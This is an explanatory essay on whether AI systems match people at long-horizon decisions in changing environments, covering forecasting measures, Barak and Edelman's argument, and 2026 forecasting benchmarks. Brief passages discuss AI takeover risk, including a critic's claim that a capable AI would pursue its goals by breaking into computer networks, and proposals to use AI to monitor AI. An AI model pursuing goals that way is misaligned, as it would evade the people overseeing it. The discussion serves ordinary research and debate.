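# AI and human decision-making over long horizons in changing environments: evidence and measurement

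## What makes a decision long-horizon and an environment adaptive

A long-horizon decision is one that nobody can judge for months or years because its results arrive so late. An adaptive environment changes in the meantime, through outside causes or because other people respond to what the decision-maker does. Executives, investors and governments often work under both conditions. AI systems now forecast events, steer cars and manage simulated companies, and researchers want to know whether they can make such decisions as well as people do. The answer depends on a few terms that different fields use differently, especially "horizon".

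The decisions facing the owner of a small bakery illustrate most of the problem. This week she must forecast how many loaves customers will want next week, set her prices, and choose whether to sign a ten-year lease on a second branch. She can check the forecast in seven days. She will see sales at the new prices the same afternoon, but the baker across the road will see those prices too and may change his. He may take a month to respond, so the first week's takings are a poor guide to whether her prices were wise. She may need five years of accounts to judge the lease, and even then she can't compare them with what would have happened if she hadn't signed it.

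### Three meanings of "horizon"

Forecasters often use "horizon" to mean lead time, the gap between a forecast and the outcome it concerns. Judging a decision requires the decision horizon, the time between the decision and the results that should settle whether it was a good one. In AI research, "horizon" often means task length, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses this last meaning in its running scoreboard, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its "time horizon" therefore describes how long the work takes people, not how long a system can run alone. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

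The time a task takes can differ greatly from its decision horizon. A programmer may need ten hours to write a module that automatic tests can check in a minute, so the task is long but has almost no decision horizon. An investor can move her savings into one company's shares in a minute but may wait ten years to learn whether she should have. A forecast's lead time can also be much shorter than the horizon of the decision it informs. Before signing the lease, the baker wants to know whether the council will approve a block of flats next door at its meeting next month. That forecast has a lead time of a month, but the decision about the lease has a horizon of years.

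A decision can have a short horizon even when its effects last for decades. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman give the example of a bridge, which must stay stable for decades but whose stability engineers can test before anyone builds it. They distinguish work that people can evaluate on its own merits when it arrives, such as a design or a piece of software, from strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried them out. They count choosing shares to maximise next week's return as short-term, and planning to maximise a company's value over a decade as long-term. They expect AI to have its main advantage in short-term work.

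The line between short and long horizons follows job titles less neatly than their examples suggest. One reader replied under the essay that scientists have long-term programmes too. Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, was not obviously useful until Perelman turned it into a proof. A single piece of work can also have two decision horizons, depending on what is being judged. Tests show today that the programmer's module works, but it may take two years to find out whether its design makes the program easy to extend.

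*The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that the time a task takes is a poor measure of its difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to traverse the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's feat three-fifths as hard. The essay also objects that AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, consist mostly of tasks whose success criteria can be stated precisely in advance and checked automatically. This objection matters more for long-horizon decisions, because such tasks have short decision horizons almost by construction, however many hours they take. A system could therefore progress from one-hour to hundred-hour tasks without providing any direct evidence about whether it should choose the baker's second branch.

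### Stable, drifting and reactive environments

Suppose the baker has three years of sales records. Each entry pairs what she knew beforehand, such as the weekday and the weather (x), with the number of loaves customers wanted (y). She is making a static prediction if one stable process produced all those pairs and will keep producing them, and if her forecast doesn't affect what customers do. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) write that the predominant formulation of machine learning treats the process behind the data as fixed, whatever any model predicts.

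In a non-stationary environment, the joint distribution of x and y changes over time, which is called concept drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) factors this distribution as P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) × P_t(y | x), where t is time. A run of wet summers changes P_t(x) because the baker sees more rainy days, though customers still buy the same amount on a rainy day. A fashion for eating less bread changes P_t(y | x) because she now sells less on the same kind of Saturday. Her old rule of thumb is still usable after the first change but wrong after the second.

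Definitions of drift differ on whether regular change counts. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) includes repeating patterns, such as differences between weekday and weekend travel. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the term for unforeseeable change and treats seasonal differences between summer and winter as part of the rule itself. The narrower definition is probably more useful for judging decision-makers, because a baker who has worked through three Decembers deserves little credit for coping with a fourth. A regime change is an abrupt shift in the process, as when a price boom ends in collapse or a town's largest employer closes. Records from before the shift may then mislead more than they help, and no records from after it exist yet.

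An environment is reactive when it changes in response to the forecaster's or agent's outputs. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give two examples. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it, and the road fills. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. D(θ) is the same for every θ in a static environment, but in a reactive one the choice of model partly determines the data that will later test it. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the main challenge is that the parameters that best fitted the original data are most likely no longer the best for the data that results from deploying them.

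A forecast needs a way to cause such effects. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recall a distinction that the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew in 1954 between private predictions, which cannot affect events, and public ones, which can. The baker's estimate looks private as long as it stays in her notebook. But if she bakes 200 loaves because she forecast 200, she cannot sell 240, even if customers want that many. If she records sales as demand, her books will never show that a forecast was too low.

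The setting reacts more plainly to her prices, because the rival can respond to them. A setting can also react without a rival, as the loan for a second branch would leave her less cash for lean months whatever anyone else did. *Building Human-Like Artificial Agents* (Gonzalez, 2023) follows a 1962 account by Edwards that covers all these cases. In that account, dynamic environments require a series of interdependent decisions while conditions change because of the decision-maker's own past choices, factors beyond her control, or both.

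When both causes operate, the record alone is rarely enough to tell them apart. Gower-Winter and colleagues call the change performative drift when a predictive model induces it and intrinsic drift when something else does, and they point out that ordinary drift detectors cannot distinguish the two. If sales fall in the month after a price rise, the baker cannot tell from her sales figures whether her rival undercut her or fewer people were shopping on the street. She would have to experiment by raising prices in some weeks and not in others, but her rival would see those changes too and could react to them.

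### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

In open-loop evaluation, a tester gives a planner recorded situations and scores its outputs against the record, but the outputs don't affect what happens next. For example, the tester could show an AI pricing system each morning in the baker's ledger from last year and compare the price it proposes with the price the baker charged. This method is easy to run and repeat, but it cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with others or the ability to recover, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains for self-driving cars.

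In closed-loop evaluation, the planner acts and the tester scores what follows, including the effects of the planner's own errors. If a system running a bakery prices bread too high on Monday, it starts Tuesday with stale bread and less cash, and a rival bakery has had a day to notice. Unless the test runs in a real shop, someone has to simulate the rival, and the simulation may be unrealistic.

In some tests, only part of the environment responds to the system's decisions. *DriveE2E* (2025) lets a simulated car move freely, and its moves affect what it encounters next, but the other vehicles replay recorded journeys and never respond to it. A similar test for a bakery would let the system's prices change the bakery's stock and cash but keep the rival's prices as recorded last year. A reckless price cut could look excellent in such a test because the rival would never match it.

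### The Brier score

Forecasts in the form of probabilities need a measure that rewards honesty. The usual one goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a short paper from the US Weather Bureau. Write p for the forecast probability and o for the outcome, with o = 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The modern form of the score is the mean squared difference over n questions:

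Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower score is better. Suppose the baker forecasts each week the probability that demand will pass 1,000 loaves. Over four weeks she gives 80%, 60%, 30% and 90%, and demand passes 1,000 in the first and last weeks. Her squared errors are 0.04, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.125. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always answered 50% would score 0.25, a baseline that *AIA Forecaster* (2025) also gives. Brier's original version added the squared errors for both possible outcomes, so its scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.

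Kolassa explains in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that squaring the errors keeps forecasters from gaining by exaggerating. If the true chance is 70% and the baker knows it, stating 70% gives her an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30. With unsquared differences the scores would be 0.42 and 0.30, so exaggerating would give her the lower, and so better, score.

The score also depends on the questions. Kolassa separates out a component called uncertainty, which reflects only how often the events occurred. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who knew only that frequency and said 30% every time would score 0.21 on the modern scale. Had it rained only once, a forecaster who said 10% every time would have scored 0.09. A better score on next-week questions than on next-decade questions therefore means little without a simple baseline's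 score on each set.

The Brier score is also of limited use for the bakery's other problems. Prices contain no probability to score, and their natural measure is profit. The lease yields a single outcome, which can be bad even if the decision was sound.

### What it means to match people

Suppose an AI system scores 0.16 on a set of demand questions, where lower is better. The average baker scores 0.20, the best baker 0.14, a panel that pools its forecasts 0.15, and a baker who consults the AI system before answering 0.13. The system's score is better than the average baker's but worse than the other three, although the questions and the system's answers are the same in each comparison.

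Published tests compare AI systems with people from all along this range. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework by Google researchers, distinguishes a system that scores above the median of a human sample from one that reaches its 99th percentile. It also mentions the sample maximum as a stronger test, though one whose uncertainty is hard to quantify. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, collected forecasts from the general public and from superforecasters, people with a record of being among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. The choice of comparison group also affects units of measurement. METR (2026) acknowledges that top engineers would finish its tasks faster than the skilled professionals whose times set the task lengths. With shorter task lengths, the same AI system would have a shorter "time horizon".

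The best human attempt on each task is a stricter standard than it may seem, because there may be no single expert who could meet it on every task. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best result as its expert baseline. If a system and two experts were equally skilled and each attempted every task once, the system would get the best result on only about a third of tasks.

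Combining people's forecasts also raises the standard for comparison. If one baker says 90% and another 50%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13. Their pooled forecast of 70% scores 0.09. Under this rule, an averaged forecast never scores worse than its members do on average, even if they haven't talked to one another. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* applies this point to ForecastBench's human baseline, which comes from superforecasters who worked largely alone in July 2024 and did little updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has a stake in the answer, but the objection is fair because superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and the AI systems in the comparison have kept improving since then.

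An AI system can also be compared with a person who uses AI tools. Under the Google framework, human participants should have at least the same tools as the AI systems. *TasteVal* partly meets this standard, giving its experts the same AI coding assistant as the systems under test but forbidding AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results. That restriction is sensible for isolating human judgement, but less so for predicting who would do better at work, where people can use whatever helps. Barak and Edelman therefore imagine a contest between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other all AI. The baker likewise needs to know whether handing over the lease decision would work out better than making it herself with the system's forecasts. A system could decide better than she does alone but worse than she would with its forecasts.

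## Does greater intelligence help less as the horizon grows?

Nobody knows what trade will be like in ten years on the street where the baker wants her second branch, and a far more intelligent adviser may not predict it much better than she can. Barak and Edelman built a general argument on this idea in 2022, in response to the fear that AI systems with long-term goals will take control away from people. They accepted that such systems may come to exist and may process information far better than any person, but doubted that this would give the systems a large advantage in setting strategy over people who have AI tools of their own.

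### The argument and its evidence

Barak and Edelman argue that the advantage of superior intelligence should grow with the forecasting horizon at first, peak at a middle horizon and then fade. The further ahead a forecaster looks, the more the outcome depends on things that nobody can know yet. At short and middle horizons, skill and data still matter a lot, and an elaborate model can beat a simple one by a wide margin. But in their view, many real systems become unpredictable at some finite horizon. Beyond it, the best available forecast is a rule of thumb such as the historical average, which a mediocre forecaster can apply as well as a brilliant one. They place strategies for companies and countries past the peak because these take years to play out and depend on many people who are hard to predict.

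Their main example is the weather. Better technology has made forecasts much more accurate, but accuracy still falls sharply with lead time, and intensive computer simulations are most useful for forecasts days to weeks ahead. Looking at the sky is often enough to predict the next hour, while the climate average does nearly as well as any other method for a date next spring. They think forecasts of the wider economy follow the same pattern.

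The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments identified the first superforecasters, advises forecasters to skip "clocklike" questions, which simple rules answer well, and "cloud-like" ones, on which even sophisticated models do no better than chance. Effort helps most on the questions in between. This supports the idea of a middle zone, but Tetlock sorts questions by difficulty, which depends only partly on lead time. For example, the number of 70-year-olds in 2050 is easier to forecast than next month's exchange rate.

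Barak and Edelman's evidence about people comes from Swedish army entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues matched to men's later occupations. On a scale with an average of about 5, doctors scored 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2. The chief executives earned about three times as much as the doctors, but their scores were only 0.85 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.2 for the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

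Several readers thought this evidence showed little. The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that test scores may stop measuring the relevant abilities beyond a certain point, and that business acumen and military genius plainly exist. Another reader took chief executives' high pay, above-average scores and ability to move between companies as evidence that their intelligence matters to firms. A third pointed to *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, which uses the same Swedish data and finds that chief executives' cognitive ability rises modestly with company size and pay. The figures Barak and Edelman cite also rise with company size, from 5.8 in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 in the largest.

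Barak answered that a leader's success depends heavily on the fit between person and situation. For example, Steve Jobs built Apple into the world's largest company but failed with NeXT, the computer company he ran between his two periods at Apple. That may be true, but the Swedish comparison still doesn't support diminishing returns. Medical schools select for examination results, while people become chief executives through ambition, contacts, inheritance or founding a firm, so the average scores reflect how each occupation recruits. We can't infer from them how much better a company would do with a more intelligent chief executive, let alone one far outside the human range. The case for diminishing returns therefore has to rest on the limits of prediction.

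### Two limits on prediction

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. A forecaster who measures today's state with an error of δ will be wrong by about δ × e^(λt) after time t, where λ is the rate at which errors grow. If Δ is the largest error she can tolerate, her forecasts remain useful for a time of about

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose that errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. If a forecaster measures temperature to within 0.1 degrees and can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees, her forecast stays useful for five doublings, or ten days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate add about ten doublings, or 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only about 20 more. In the real atmosphere, each further improvement adds less time than the last, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in whole weather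 systems.

The formula assumes that the forecaster already knows the laws of the system. This is roughly true for weather, but nobody knows the laws that govern a company or a country. There, a more intelligent forecaster might gain a great deal from a better model before the limit on measurement began to matter. One critic of the essay made this point briefly, saying that people have not reached the limits of predictive ability.

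A different limit applies to quantities that wander around a long-run average, as the bakery's weekly sales might. Let x be the amount by which this week's sales differ from their average, and suppose that on average 90% of any difference survives into the next week:

x(next week) = 0.9 × x(this week) + a random shock

Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive series with coefficient 0.9. After h weeks, 0.9^h of today's difference x remains, and new shocks account for the rest of that week's difference. The best possible forecast from past sales is therefore 0.9^h × x. It explains 0.9^(2h) of the variance, because variance is in squared units, which is 81% one week ahead and 12% ten weeks ahead.

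This simple case is enough to produce the peak that Barak and Edelman describe. Suppose an expert knows the coefficient and two other people don't. One of the two always forecasts no change from this week, and the other always forecasts the long-run average. The table gives each forecaster's mean squared error as a percentage of the variance of sales, so lower is better.

| Weeks ahead | "No change" | "Long-run average" | Expert | Expert's lead over the better simple rule |
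|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 19% | 1 point |
| 3 | 54% | 100% | 47% | 7 points |
| 7 | 104% | 100% | 77% | 23 points |
| 10 | 130% | 100% | 88% | 12 points |
| 20 | 176% | 100% | 99% | 1 point |

The expert's knowledge helps most when she forecasts about seven weeks ahead. She has almost no advantage at one week, because "no change" is a good forecast, or at twenty weeks, when no forecast is much better than predicting the average.

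The ceiling applies only to a forecaster who has no information except past sales. One who learns that the town's largest employer will close in the spring can predict one of the "random" shocks. A more intelligent forecaster may therefore do better at long lead times by finding information that others missed, even when they can learn nothing more from past sales. The calculation also depends on the long-run average staying constant.

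### What the replies to the argument add

One commenter agreed that there is a peak but thought Barak and Edelman were wrong about what peaks. In their sketch, a forecaster needs only limited skill to do as well as possible at long horizons, because no one can beat a simple rule. The commenter argued that the skill needed usually keeps rising, since even a very chaotic system contains some structure that is hard to find, and that the marginal benefit of more intelligence rises and then falls. The table fits the commenter's version better. Twenty weeks ahead, the expert still needs to know the coefficient to make the best forecast, but knowing it gains her only one point.

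Whether a gain of one point matters depends on the stakes. Another critic argued that small predictive gains can decide a conflict. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy may choose the better day to attack, and an investor who can place large bets needs only a slight advantage. But the investor needs to bet many times, because someone who wins 51% of even bets has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 bets of equal size and only a 51% chance after one. The baker will sign one or two leases in her life, so she would hardly notice a slight advantage in judging them. An AI system that advised thousands of shops could benefit from the same advantage, provided its mistakes in different shops were largely independent.

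Kosoy objected mainly to the use of a long-run average. Chaos destroys information about the starting point when a system moves within fixed bounds and settles into a stationary distribution, a stable pattern of how often each state occurs. But economic output and technology have kept growing for a long time, and physical limits on them are far away. Kosoy concluded that this leaves ample room for an AI system to plan better than people over the long term. In a growing economy, errors in the assumed growth rate also compound. Forecasts that assume growth of 2% and 3% a year differ by 1% after one year and by 34% after thirty.

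Barak replied that such a series has a predictable component, which may grow but is best approximated by a fairly simple baseline, and a chaotic one, which is just noise in the long run. He added that highly complex rules are more sensitive to noise, and cited theorems about functions of yes-or-no inputs. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts each have a 10% chance of being recorded wrongly. A rule that uses only one of them gives the right answer 90% of the time. A rule that depends on whether the number of yeses is odd is right only about 55% of the time, because any single error reverses the answer. Similarly, a plan that needs a rival to make each of ten expected replies fails if any one reply differs.

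However, complex strategies aren't necessarily this fragile. If each fact is as likely to be a yes as a no, a majority vote over dozens of equally unreliable facts still gives the right answer about 80% of the time. A more intelligent planner could look for strategies like this, which use a lot of information but don't depend on any one item.

Kosoy found Barak's claim about noise suspect without a more rigorous version, and argued that many processes run at once on different timescales, with the state of each fast process influencing the slower ones. A planner can begin with the slow processes and work backwards to what has to happen soon. The baker can do this on a small scale. She can't forecast her takings in any particular week seven years from now, but she knows that repaying her loan early will leave her with more choices in almost any future.

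Barak's answer is strongest for predicting growth, because anyone can extend a trend line. It is weaker for causing growth or capturing more of it than others do. Neither of them offered data on whether more intelligent planners are better at causing or capturing growth over decades.

### Steering without forecasting

People often reach a distant goal without being able to forecast the path. A child balancing a broomstick on her palm doesn't know where its tip would be in ten seconds if she stopped moving, but she keeps it upright by watching it and shifting her hand. This kind of control through feedback requires much less foresight than prediction does.

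Suppose that any deviation doubles at each step and that each step also adds a new disturbance of about one unit. If nobody intervenes, the first disturbance alone grows to about 1,000 units after ten steps, and no forecaster with ordinary instruments could say where the system will be after thirty. But a controller who measures the deviation at every step and cancels it before it doubles only has to deal with the latest disturbance. She can keep the system near its target indefinitely while looking only one step ahead.

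This weakens the link between poor forecasts and poor strategy. A company that notices its mistakes each week and corrects them faster than its rivals may lead the market after ten years without a ten-year plan. It needs a short-horizon skill, the kind at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to be strongest. One of their critics similarly argued that a very capable system would pursue its goals through simple plans in areas where it already had an advantage, such as breaking into computer networks, rather than through elaborate long-term plans.

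Feedback has to arrive in time, though. If the controller in the example learns of each disturbance ten steps late, the disturbance has already grown a thousandfold. The decision-maker must also be able to correct course. The baker can change her prices every Monday, but once she has signed the lease, she owes the rent whatever she learns. Control through feedback therefore helps much more with long campaigns made up of small, reversible steps than with single commitments whose results arrive late. For those commitments, the limits on forecasting still mostly apply.

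In the discussion, Barak suggested a definition that fits this distinction, under which a strategy is purely long-term only if no combination of short-term measures of progress could explain it. By that test, weekly steering is short-term work, and people could use the same measures to supervise an AI system that did it.

### The dispute in late 2026

AI systems have since taken over much of the short-term work that the essay expected them to do, and the argument is now about the work they still do badly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones.

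*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test that forms part of their evidence. Researchers gave leading AI agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' write-ups and rejected both. Some of the directions the agents proposed impressed the reviewers, but the agents dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When their own automated reviews found faults, they mostly added caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had produced the write-ups and may have favoured their own approach. Still, chaos had little to do with these failures, because the agents received useful feedback within days and responded to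 it badly.

Other results from the same autumn also show uneven ability. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Testers could measure that gain directly, so the difficulty of verifying success probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

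None of these tests involved a decision horizon of years, but they bear on long-horizon decisions, which are an extreme case of work that nobody can verify quickly. The chasm and the limits of prediction are different obstacles, however. Better training might supply strategic judgement if AI systems lack it because their training rewards mostly what graders can check, but no training will help them predict the future of the baker's street if that future is unpredictable in principle.

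Kapoor and his co-authors also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Intelligence alone doesn't make patients respond sooner. However, they also ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could make testing faster. Institutions partly determine how long a decision horizon is, and people can sometimes shorten it.

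The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a very different outlook on the same day in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That work includes running companies, so they make no exception for long horizons.

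Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland's team converts into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Extrapolating from there with simple models, they forecast the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a less than 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. They acknowledge the miss, which shows how badly specialists can misjudge a fast-changing process even a few months ahead.

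Others read the evidence more cautiously. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter real-world tasks than such forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. But even if the AI Futures Project is right about research, its evidence comes from a field where many experiments return results within days or weeks, so it is not direct evidence about strategies that take ten years to judge. The evidence may still be relevant to those strategies, because a company whose research runs twice as fast can change what happens over the next ten years without being able to predict it.

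Barak has more recently argued for human control on grounds other than the horizon. According to Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak wants people to stay in charge by using AI to monitor and control AI, and by keeping well-behaved systems ahead of dangerous ones. He expects a quick loss of control on the current path. This view is compatible with diminishing returns to foresight, since a system could gain power through steps that each benefit it within days. But it fits poorly with the essay's doubts about whether AI would take control at all.

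Even if the 2022 argument is entirely right, it gives people only weak protection. It implies that at very long horizons a person and a far more intelligent AI system will both do about as well as a rule of thumb, so the person has no advantage. Barak expected trust to settle the matter, because people would accept an AI leader only if it were better by a huge margin. But a board of directors that cared mostly about cost could choose whichever of the two was cheaper.

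## How accurate are AI and human forecasters at different lead times?

Forecasting tournaments offer the simplest test of whether skill matters less at long lead times. Most of their questions are about events that the forecasts don't noticeably affect, such as elections, oil prices and court rulings. During 2026, AI systems became about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions like these. But nearly all the evidence is about events less than a year away, and much of it is about events only weeks away. For longer lead times, there is a little evidence about people and almost none about AI.

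### How an AI forecasting system works

The leading systems use large language models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, inside software that makes them research a question before answering it. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) described an early version that searched for relevant information, generated forecasts and combined them. On average, its accuracy came close to that of a human crowd's combined forecast. Cassi AI, a company that had one of the strongest systems of 2026, uses a similar method, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Its software turns a question into sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material and discards anything irrelevant or outdated. Several models then make forecasts, and another uses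 their reasoning to produce a final probability.

Suppose the baker asks such a system whether the council will approve the flats next door by the end of March. The system might first estimate the chance that the council will decide by then, and put it at 90% based on past agendas. It might then estimate the chance that the decision will be an approval. If the council approved 80 of the last 100 similar applications, that frequency, which forecasters call a base rate, is 80%. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 gives 72%, which the system would then adjust for details such as a petition from the neighbours. If three models estimate 60%, 70% and 75%, the system could report the median, 70%.

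Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives the same instructions to every model it compares. Before stating a probability, each model must write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer. The instructions also say that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is more sensible for a question about next month than for one about the next ten years.

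AI systems have an advantage in forecasting because they work quickly. In the newsletter Telling the Future, a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen argues that people often use judgement because a proper analysis would take too long. Preseen's system can do a week of a person's research in half an hour, and for one question it read election results in Amharic. The forecaster admits that such systems sometimes misapply probability, give too much weight to their own reasoning and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

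### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. Karger and colleagues designed it with two types of question. Software generates dataset questions from public records, such as whether a French weather station will be warmer on a given date than it is now. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. One market question asked whether Cavendish bananas would fall below half of world banana exports before 2035.

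In July 2024, 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public answered questions from a set of 200. The superforecasters' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best AI model. The institute now converts these scores to an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The superforecasters' index score is 69.

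AI systems now answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered in 2024, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reconstructs the method for market questions from the published code. The institute treats the market's squared error on a question as the question's difficulty and subtracts it from the forecaster's squared error. By August 2026, the answers to 57 of the superforecasters' market questions were known. The superforecasters' Brier score on these was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. The institute then adds back the market's average error across all questions, 0.0769, and converts the total to 75.6 points.

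That average changes as new questions resolve. The superforecasters' published market score fell by 4.7 points in four months although their forecasts stayed the same. Scores are therefore comparable only if they were published on the same day.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. It tested whether each system's overall accuracy differed from the superforecasters' and found p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. None of these results is strong enough to reject equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either, because the tests could easily miss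 a modest human lead.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI model had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgement because they often concern one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up records quickly. It warned that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the results were more consistent with parity than with superiority. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives slightly later figures of 68.9 points for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special preparation.

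Good Judgment's objection that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and involved little teamwork or updating has some merit, but less than the company suggests. Karger and colleagues report that superforecasters could see one another's forecasts and discuss the questions from about halfway through the nine-day exercise. AI entrants also submit one set of forecasts per round and can't revise it later, so the lack of updating is more a difference between the test and real forecasting work than unfair treatment of the humans. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also makes complaints that are harder to answer. An average of only eight superforecasters considered each question, half the company's usual minimum, and AI developers have since been able to study the question formats and prepare for them.

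A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier post, *How well can large language models predict the future*, had the opposite worry. The reader thought it unfair to compare one AI model with the median of many superforecasters, which benefits from pooling. This matters less for systems like Cassi's, which combine several models.

Good Judgment's most important objection for long-horizon decisions is that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions, mostly those with the shortest lead times, had resolved by April 2026. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would replace the old human forecasts, but long-range questions would not resolve sooner. No results from that round seem to have appeared by early December.

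### Comparisons with the market price

Entrants in ForecastBench receive the market price for each market question, recorded ten days before their forecasts are due, and can copy it. Good Judgment cites a finding by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. None was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the lucky results expected from so many tests. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Dominus also judged these two on their own, without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017.

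Dominus says the 442 entries were less accurate than the price they had received, which slightly overstates the result. The test compared them with the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate. The institute argues that the newer price is the right standard for entrants that can look things up online. Still, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than if they had simply copied the older price.

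Seeing the market price helped the institute's own baseline models considerably. On market questions they scored 51.5 points without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. Parity on market questions therefore means that the best AI system is about as good as superforecasters at improving on a crowd's forecast. This is weak evidence of how well AI would answer the baker's question about the flats next door, because no prediction market covers it.

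Evidence from outside ForecastBench is mixed. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested an AI system on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards and found that it matched the market without beating it. The system's explanations listed market trackers as a main source. Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, though it has an interest in the comparison. The Hindustan Times reports that the startup FutureSearch made 6% in about three months by betting where its AI disagreed with a prediction market. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These gains suggest that some market prices can be beaten, but one trader's large win among many traders is weak evidence about AI systems in general.

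### The Metaculus tournaments

On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Preseen's system came third in the spring Cup. The current Cup runs until January 1, 2027.

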